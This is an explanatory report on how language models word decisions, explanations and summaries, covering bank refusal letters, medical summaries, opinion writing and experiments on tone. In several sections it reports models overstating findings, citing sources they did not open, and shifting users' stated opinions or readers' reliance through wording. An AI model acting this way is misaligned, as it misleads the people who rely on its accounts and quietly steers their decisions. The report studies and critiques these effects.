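Arunkumar measured how well such tests separate explanations that give recourse from those that don't. A test's score is the chance that it rates a random explanation that gives recourse above a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 50 percent. Checking that the explanation named the reason for a refusal scored 93 percent for the small open models when there was only one reason. The same check scored 49 percent across all 20 models when there were several. Of the explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37 percent would still have left the person with another refusal.

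A language model is useful as a judge only if it is asked the right question. Three judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings separated the two kinds of explanation barely better than chance, at 56 to 62 percent. Arunkumar also asked the judges whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation named. On that question, GPT-6 Luna scored 97 percent and Gemma-4-31B 92 percent, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 67 percent. Before relying on a judge, a bank would need to check it against exact results from the rules, and a bank that can compute those results has little need for the judge.

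*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a test where models both applied the rules and justified the result. In one example, a model correctly rejects an insurance claim that the policy doesn't cover, but wrongly gives a missed deadline as the reason, overlooking a valid waiver. When decisions were correct, the best of 17 automatic evaluators scored 58 percent at telling complete justifications from incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best evaluator when wrong decisions were included, scored 53 percent on the correct decisions alone.

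### From valid recourse to advice that works

Recourse validity is an easy standard to meet, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work. The letter about debts and income meets it, since a higher income would solve both the debt problem and the rent problem. But the applicant may well pay off her debts instead, and the bank will then refuse her because of her rent.

Arunkumar tested the advice as written by having a model list the specific changes each explanation proposed, then running the rules on the application with exactly those changes. Three small models that had to say what the applicant should change proposed usable changes in 81 to 86 percent of cases, but these led to approval in only 17 to 21 percent. Thirteen models, including Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote explanations addressed to the applicant, and none gave working advice in more than 56 percent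 of cases. Their prompt asked only why the application had failed, so some of the explanations may have contained no specific advice. Nobody checked the extracted changes by hand.

Between 45 and 86 percent of the multi-reason refusals in the three benefit systems depended on something the applicant can't change, such as citizenship or a permanent ban. No advice can work in these cases, and an honest letter would say that reapplying is pointless. Arunkumar didn't measure whether models tell applicants this.

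### What American lenders must disclose

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* notes that it is not enough to say she failed to meet "internal standards" or reach a qualifying credit score. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), interprets the rule in its *Comment for 1002.9* to mean that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

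Under this rule, a lender could still make the same kind of mistake as the housing authority. The CFPB advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so a lender that follows this advice may omit a fifth rule that would block her next application. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that she has lived at her address for too short a time. The lender must name any fact that triggers an automatic refusal. This seems to favour listing every broken rule when each is enough for a refusal, but the comment doesn't address cases with several automatic refusals at once.

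Lenders used fixed wording for these notices long before language models existed. The CFPB's sample form is a checklist, with entries like "Insufficient number of credit references provided". In a later circular, the CFPB warned lenders that use AI not to tick the closest match if it didn't give the real reason. It withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents, though NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* notes that the CFPB didn't question their content in the withdrawal notice. Lenders must still give accurate reasons because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation, and a 2026 revision of the regulation kept the notice requirements.

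Congress expected adverse action notices to make lenders less inclined to discriminate, because they would have to explain their decisions, and to show applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient", according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. To discourage discrimination, a notice must give the reasons that actually drove the decision. To help applicants, it must also give reasons they can use, and these may not be the same ones.

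### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers agree that a faithful explanation accurately reflects how a decision depends on the facts, but they measure this in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three measures and proves that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* measures whether the cited facts alone support the decision. *Comprehensiveness* measures whether the decision loses its support without those facts. *Infidelity* applies to explanations that score each fact's importance, and measures how badly those scores predict what happens when the facts change.

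These measures were designed for models that produce a score, but they also work on the housing refusal if a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The explanation that cites only the assets gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because excess assets alone keep the result at 1. It gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because the result is still 1 when the assets are brought under the limit. No pair of importance numbers can score perfectly on infidelity. Fixing either problem alone changes nothing, so the numbers for the assets and the home should both be 0. But fixing both turns the refusal into an approval, so the two numbers should add up to 1.

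A lender therefore has to choose what its notices should capture. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for credit-scoring models. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved one, divides the difference between their scores among the factors, and reports those with the largest shares.

Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to a risk score when they occur together, but nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender has the wrong figure for an applicant's credit use, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

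Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this problem but fail on the housing refusal, where changing either factor alone has no effect. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a universal replacement. In a system with a separate wording layer, the choice of method determines which reasons enter the decision record, so the model's explanation can match that record perfectly and still omit the reason the applicant most needs.

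### Which errors become rarer as models improve

When models have to find the reasons for a decision themselves, larger models leave reasons out less often. Zhao and colleagues saw this in each of the three model families they tested, though the size of the improvement varied. Among correct decisions, the share with an incomplete justification fell from 77 percent in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 49 percent in one with 70 billion. In the Qwen3.5 family, it fell only from 25.4 percent at 9 billion parameters to 24.8 percent at 27 billion.

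The code that applies a bank's rules can also list the reasons for a refusal, so the bank doesn't have to wait for a better model. When Arunkumar put the complete list in the prompt, three small models gave valid recourse in 95 percent of refusals on average, up from 31 percent. Frontier models did about as well without the list.

Models already rarely get numbers wrong when code supplies them. In the sleep reports, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got 0.4 percent of their numbers wrong, so a more capable model could reduce these errors only slightly.

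More expensive models gave fewer unsupported causes on some tasks but not others. When a model prepared the facts for the writer, the share of reports with an unsupported cause fell steadily with price, from 16.8 percent for the cheapest model to 7.8 percent for the most expensive. The more expensive models also made fewer of these mistakes when one prompt covered the whole job, but they mostly made more when finding the causes was a separate step. Six models and one product are too few to establish a general trend, so for now it is safer for code to supply the list of permitted causes.

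When a lender designs the decision record, it chooses how many reasons a notice should contain and whether to put the most influential factors ahead of the ones an applicant can most easily change. Better models also can't determine what those choices should be, and will only reproduce them more reliably.

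## Comparisons of summaries and drafts with what they were meant to say

A decision record lists a fixed set of facts, so code can check a letter against it. Often, though, people give a language model a scientific article or their own opinion and ask it only to shorten the text or word it better. The model is still supposed to take the content from what it was given, but that content isn't broken into fields that code can check. A model can get every number right and still change how strong a claim is or whom it covers, because these depend on small words like "was", "may" and "in this trial".

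### How a summary broadens a result

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. Coders marked a text as generalized if its conclusions did at least one of these things:

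- made a claim about a whole category without saying how many members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

One abstract reports that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Changing "was" to "is" turns one trial's result into a lasting fact about the drug. The sentence also leaves out the placebo and the 26 weeks, so a doctor can't tell what the drug was better than, or for how long. The phrase "treatment option" presents the drug as something to prescribe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went further than Llama 3.3 with a different abstract, whose results supported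 using the Mediterranean diet. It wrote that the diet "should be considered".

The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
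| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 contained generalized conclusions more often than the abstracts did, by 26 to 73 percentage points. Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and overall it roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this.

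*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of medical research, written by human experts for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely to generalize than the full articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of the same articles than in the experts' summaries.

But almost all of the effect in the abstracts comes from medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from other journals, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion. With a plain request, 88 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of them did too, as did 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's and 86 of Claude 2's. Leading medical journals prefer to report results in the past tense, and a model that writes in a more ordinary style doesn't follow that convention. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so some of them may be true, but a doctor who asks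 for a summary of a trial hasn't asked the model to extend the findings.

Readers seem to notice such differences. In earlier research, undergraduates thought that unqualified general claims applied more widely than past-tense ones. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people and two chatbots rate conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople considered such claims more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist checking a summary might therefore approve a sentence that patients will interpret more broadly than she does.

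A doctor who reads a model's summary of a trial still decides what to prescribe, but the wording of the summary can change what she believes the trial found.

### Whether newer models summarize more carefully

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse. The odds of a generalized conclusion were about 2.6 times higher than in the abstracts for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, 9 times higher for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times higher for Llama 3.3. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with 41 generalized summaries to ChatGPT-4o's 65. The Claude models were closest to the abstracts, but their counts of generalized summaries also rose, from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This may be because companies train models on human ratings, and people may give higher ratings to confident answers that seem to apply to everyone.

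Researchers have since tested newer models on related tasks. They used different measures, so their percentages aren't comparable with those from 2025.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers as news and paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports. Another model then judged whether one sentence in each pair sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. For example, "X causes Y" is more certain than "X may cause Y". The table shows how often the rewrite was more or less certain than the original, with the smallest model in each family first.

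| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 24% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% | 15% | 10% |
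| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

In the news task, the larger Claude and GPT models exaggerated certainty less often than the smallest ones, but the larger Gemini model did not. GPT-5.4 was twice as likely to weaken a claim as to strengthen it. In radiology, size made no consistent difference. People agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so these judgements are somewhat uncertain, though the judging model matched the average human rating better than a typical person did.

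A specific instruction worked better here than the general request for accuracy had in 2025. Belem and colleagues told five models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. The share of news rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining changes made claims too strong about as often as too weak, so claims were about as certain as the originals on average, but this doesn't help a patient who reads only one report.

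The two experiments produced conflicting results when most of the randomness was removed from the models' choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer overgeneralizations and recommend doing this, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion in every model.

Small changes can also build up when models rewrite each other's text. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20 percent sounded more certain after one round and 40 percent after five. The same could happen in a system that passes text through several models before anyone reads it.

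Results for whole medical documents vary widely. In complete radiology reports, Belem and colleagues found a change in certainty in only 2 to 5 percent of the sentences they could match with the original. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found far more distortion when three smaller models summarized clinical notes for another clinician and rewrote them for patients. Of the findings that the models kept, only 34 to 46 percent had the same level of certainty, and 38 to 45 percent became definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Du and colleagues counted only findings that the notes had marked with words such as "possible" or "no", which may explain part of the difference. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the best rate of unchanged certainty to 63 percent. The versions for patients were worse than those for clinicians, and patients are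 less able to spot a mistake.

Recognizing uncertainty is not the models' main problem. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a finding was, it chose the correct level out of five 78 percent of the time. These figures are approximate, because the correct answers came from fixed word lists and human reviewers found that only 82 percent of a sample had been extracted correctly.

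*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested the most recent models in these comparisons on a harder task, searching for sources and writing long reports from them. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched for exceptions and contrary evidence. A language model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. On the largest set of questions, 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially too strong, compared with about 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had been the most careful family in 2025, so a good result on one kind of summary doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

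These systems choose the sources and draw the conclusions as well as write up the results. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, so some of its overstatements may come from not reading the sources rather than from careless wording.

Models do best when told exactly what to look for. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on research about microbes that cause cancer and found no inventions or distortions in 75 answers each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 Nano made seven such errors and Gemini 2.5 Flash made two, although the larger models left out more than their smaller versions did. Answering set questions about a paper is a lot like filling in a decision record, which a system could do before it asks a model for prose.

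The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that newer models generally exaggerate more, but it doesn't show steady improvement either. A model's developer and the task it is given both seem to matter more than its size. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

Even a faithful summary can mislead if its source overstates the findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields, a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23 percent rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. This is consistent with models removing caution from the papers themselves, but the timing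 alone can't prove that they caused the change.

### Summaries that change the tone of the source

A summary can also be more positive or negative than its source. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) had four small or older models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 22 percent of cases, although some of these differences may be mistakes by GPT-4o-mini.

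Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare, at no more than 4 percent for any model. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In the news interviews, most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions. About 6 percent of all summaries also gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the source, which could play down a complaint at the end of a review that opens with praise.

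One of the more effective remedies is to have code divide the source into a beginning, a middle and an end, and have the model summarize each at about the same length. The model still chooses what to mention from each part, but it no longer chooses how much space each part gets, so it can't leave out the end.

These labels measure the texts, not their effect on readers. Alessa and colleagues assume that a change in framing affects people, citing earlier research that includes work in which a product's framing changed what people bought. A shopper who reads a summary still decides for herself whether to buy, but she may think she has learned the reviewer's opinion when she has read a milder version of it.

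### Opinions that a model writes for people

People who ask a model to write for them know what they think, so they should be ideally placed to check its text. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then used one of these to write a new paragraph. Participants had to edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose between it and the one they had written themselves.

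They edited the model's paragraph 23 percent of the time, usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases and preferred their own in 16 percent.

More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs and were not told about any AI. The comparison left out cases where writers had preferred their own text. With the model's help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 23 points more informative. They also seemed richer and better educated.

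The model made larger changes when the writer gave it less. Averaged over 20 such scales, the shift was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating, 10.2 when it received bullet points, 6.0 when it was asked to improve a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite one. A model that sees only a rating has to invent the reasons, so the text contains arguments the writer never gave it and is unfaithful even if the writer approves it.

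Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own descriptions of themselves, and found that the model's help had made the impressions less accurate. This is evidence against the idea that the model simply expresses people's opinions better than they can, which about half of those who preferred its paragraph gave as a reason.

Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect changed neither how often they edited the text nor how often they preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help either. Röttger and colleagues had more success when they trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find a given paragraph, and another to predict, from the bullet points for the writer's own paragraph, how extreme readers would find that paragraph. The writing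 model produced several versions, and code picked the one whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. This cut the added extremeness from 7.4 to 3.4 points.

Most checks on a wording layer compare facts, whereas this one directly limits the impression that a text makes. With it, writers preferred the model's paragraph in 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent, because readers who find a text less extreme also tend to find it less confident and less clear. Röttger and colleagues expect companies to have little incentive to accept this drop.

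Two further experiments measured how the paragraphs affected readers. In one, 802 people could each entrust up to 20 pence to the author of a paragraph, and they gave 1.6 pence more to authors who had used a model. In the other, 7,996 people stated their views on political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. Paragraphs written with a model moved their views 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than those written without one, although the writers had been asked to explain an opinion, not to persuade anyone. The difference was 2.9 points where the model had most changed how the writer came across, and there was no detectable difference where it had barely changed this.

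The distortion itself may not have made the paragraphs more persuasive. The models changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the 2.9 points may partly reflect how unconvincing the writers' originals were. The effect on readers is the same either way, because they would otherwise have read the weaker text.

The writers could change any word or reject the whole paragraph, but they still approved text that made them seem more extreme than they wanted. They had little at stake, and people might be more careful with a job application. Still, a bank that relies on an employee to approve each letter shouldn't assume that approval removes the model's influence.

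### Drafts that change the writer's mind

Röttger and colleagues' participants stated their opinions before they saw the model's text. If a model makes suggestions while someone is still writing, it may change the writer's opinion too. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

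These people could ignore every suggestion, so the decision was also theirs. But asking them whether the text matched their opinion would not have revealed the assistant's influence, because their opinion had shifted along with the text. An independent comparison requires recording their opinion before the first suggestion appears.

Doctors face a similar problem when software drafts their replies to patients. In an experiment that Shan Chen and colleagues reported in 2024, six cancer specialists answered simulated patient messages, either unaided or by editing a draft from GPT-4. The edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than the unaided replies were. A few of the drafts could have caused serious harm if sent unchanged, for example by misstating how urgently the patient needed care.

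The doctor is responsible for the reply and can change all of it, but the draft suggests whether the patient should come in today before the doctor has made that medical decision. A hospital could have the doctor record the urgency and her main advice before the software shows her any text. The model would then write the draft from her recorded decision, and code could check whether the final reply matches the urgency she chose.

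## Experiments that change the tone and keep the decision fixed

Researchers have run experiments much like the bank's comparison of two letters, showing people the same prediction, answer or verdict from an AI system in different words. Such an experiment directly measures the influence of wording if only the words change and the researchers record what people do, not just what they think of the text. Few experiments meet both conditions. A model meant to sound more persuasive or cheerful tends to change its arguments as well, and many experiments collect only ratings.

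### Persuasive explanations of the same prediction

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people make 20 judgements each. Half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course, and the other half whether people in an American census earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right between two thirds and three quarters of the time. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also read an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles.

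People followed the AI most often when its explanations were neutral, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. Only the neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase over the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive explanations came close, and the extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups.

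Although the AI was fairly accurate, relying on it more didn't make people more accurate. A follow-up analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen.

The one significant increase, from a bare prediction to a neutral explanation, isn't an effect of tone, because the explanation adds reasons. The comparison between the three styles does test tone, and it showed no reliable difference in reliance. But it doesn't fully isolate tone, because GPT-4o wrote each explanation from scratch. The versions could therefore cite different facts about the same student, and the extreme ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Participants also learned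 after every judgement whether they had been right, so they could work out how far to trust the AI, which someone who gets one letter from a bank can't do.

These results show that even a dry explanation can make people follow wrong predictions more often. If a bank uses a model to write notes for loan officers, requiring a dry, factual style may therefore not be enough to keep the officers' judgement independent.

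People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe earlier research in which, at least 90 percent of the time, people found a language model's explanations more convincing than the technical output they were based on. But the people's decisions matched the AI's no more often than before.

### Words that express certainty

A model can also keep its arguments and change only how sure it sounds. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the reasoning. The researchers planted an error in most of the explanations by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction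 or inventing a detail. They then swapped individual words so that some explanations sounded hedged ("might", "seems") and others confident ("definitely", "it is evident that").

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreed with the verdict (1–7) | Trusted the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but barely affected their agreement or trust. A survey of trust alone would have missed this effect.

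The first column probably includes explanations that had no error, because the detection rates for the three kinds of planted error average 58 percent. Some of the drop could come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the confident tone had its largest effect on missing steps, which were already the hardest errors to catch. Only 39 percent of people noticed them, compared with 69 percent for contradictions and 66 percent for invented details. Arunkumar's housing refusal has the same kind of gap, because it left out the second reason. A family that reads a confident version may be even less likely to ask whether there was another reason.

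If the decision record gives a probability, checking the letter against it can catch a false "definitely". Without any information about certainty, the record places no limit on how sure the model can make the letter sound.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated these words even more strictly. They gave people difficult geography questions and showed them only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". People then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Nobody saw an answer, so only the wording could affect their choice. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual speakers answered half of the questions in that language and half in English.

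When the opening sounded certain, people relied on the answer 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so a Japanese reader learns less from one, as Sher and McKenzie's argument would predict. A bank can therefore translate a cautious letter accurately, and readers may still take it as more certain than the original.

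Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on a plain opening, such as "The answer is", even more than on an emphatic one, so leaving out all expressions of certainty doesn't make a text cautious.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Hedging could simply make people more suspicious of every answer, leading them to reject as many good answers as bad ones. An earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found something like this, according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which tests whether better-placed hedges work better. In the earlier experiment, answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence and acceptance without making people more accurate.

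Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people in Britain recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a player sees a target pattern and describes which piece should go where. GPT-4.1 is given the available pieces, places one and reports back, but the player can't see which piece it chose. The model's reports were often uninformative and sometimes just repeated the player's own vague description. The people watching said whether they would accept each move or act on it, for example by undoing it or asking the model to explain. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece in only 36 percent of these moves.

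| What people saw | How confident the model sounded (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a description of the piece | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 57 | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 83 | 65% | 30% |

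With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. The best messages cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78.3 to 36.4 percent, almost as low as when people could see the board. But half of this improvement came from the description of the piece, which is new information rather than a change of tone. The researchers also used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, and never put one on a right move, so every hedge in that version marked a mistake.

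A real system can't use the correct answers to decide where to hedge, so in the fourth row the hedges appear where GPT-4.1 reported high uncertainty. Of the 42 hedged moves, 13 were right, and people accepted those only 49 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when the same moves had no hedge. People also accepted the mistakes that had no hedge slightly more often than before. This difference could be chance, or they may have taken the missing hedge as reassurance.

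Combined, these figures give a rough measure of how often people reacted appropriately, by accepting a right move or questioning a wrong one. They did so for about 42 percent of moves with the original messages, 56 percent with descriptions alone, 67 percent with well-placed hedges and 54 percent with the model's own hedges. The model sounded about equally unsure in both hedged versions, but only the well-placed hedges improved on descriptions alone. Participants were judging somebody else's recorded game, so the figures reflect intentions rather than actions.

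A bank should therefore treat a hedge as part of the decision, not as style. Its code can often detect that a figure is provisional, for example when a payslip is missing. If the decision record includes that fact, the model doesn't have to infer which figures to hedge.

### Friendly answers and gloomy appeals

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a friendly tone makes people accept wrong answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer to each, and half of the answers were wrong. For example, the chatbot might say that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognize themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. GPT-4.1 wrote a neutral version of each answer and then rewrote it warmly, with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". People could also chat with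 the model, search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm, with odds about twice as high for a typical participant. But warmth had no significant effect on how many questions they got right. Each question had three wrong options, so some people may only have exchanged one wrong answer for another.

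Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answer. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who already trusted chatbots consulted these sites less.

The evidence that warmth matters is fairly weak, because the effect on wrong answers was significant but several other results weren't. The two chatbots also differed only modestly in warmth. People rated the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7, a smaller change than a company makes when it replaces a stiff form letter with a chatty one.

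Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, ran a longer study in which thirteen people used an exercise coach on WhatsApp for six weeks. They tried three versions, all using GPT-4o. One was told not to show empathy, another kept the model's ordinary manner, and the third detected remarks such as "I could have done better" and responded as a health professional might. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet their step counts increased more with the empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the advice grew faster.

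If this result holds up, a tone that people don't notice can change what they do, but thirteen people are far too few to establish it. The model also wrote its messages live, so the three versions could have differed in advice as well as sympathy, although they all asked the same questions at each check-in.

In a larger experiment, tone clearly changed people's impressions but not their behaviour. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people chatted for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that collected money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, giving eight personalities. Each person then received a virtual €10 and decided how much to give.

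People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse afterwards and considered it less trustworthy and less competent. Donations didn't differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots collected slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was only borderline significant.

Across all participants, those who trusted the chatbot more also gave more, by about €1 for each additional point of trust. But pessimism lowered trust and, if anything, raised donations. People who are generous or fond of animals may be more inclined both to trust a wildlife charity's chatbot and to donate, in which case making the chatbot more trustworthy wouldn't raise their donations. A bank that tests its letters by asking customers how much they trust them could likewise be wrong to assume that a more trusted letter would change what customers do.

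This experiment changed much more than tone. The rational chatbots had to cite statistics, the emotional ones had to tell personal stories, and the pessimistic ones had to talk about loss and death and never mention hope. All of them were allowed to make up realistic data and stories. Any difference between them could therefore come from the content. Some of the personalities also didn't come across as intended. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people recognized the submissive manner when the chatbot was also optimistic.

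With about 45 people for each personality, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences. The bank would need nearly 300 readers of each letter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 insurance sales per hundred letters. An experiment that finds no significant effect on behaviour may still have missed one that a bank would care about.

### Making an unwelcome verdict easier to hear

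Some changes of tone may help the reader. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studied *conversational receptiveness*, which means showing that you have considered the other person's view while still disagreeing with it. A receptive writer hedges, mentions points of agreement and acknowledges the other side. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the most popular reply said yes, and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict.

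The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of the rewrites. That is a good result for blunt comments about family quarrels, but at the same rate, a bank that softened 100,000 refusal letters would change the decision in 2,100 of them. A bank's decisions are simpler to state and check, so its error rate should be much lower.

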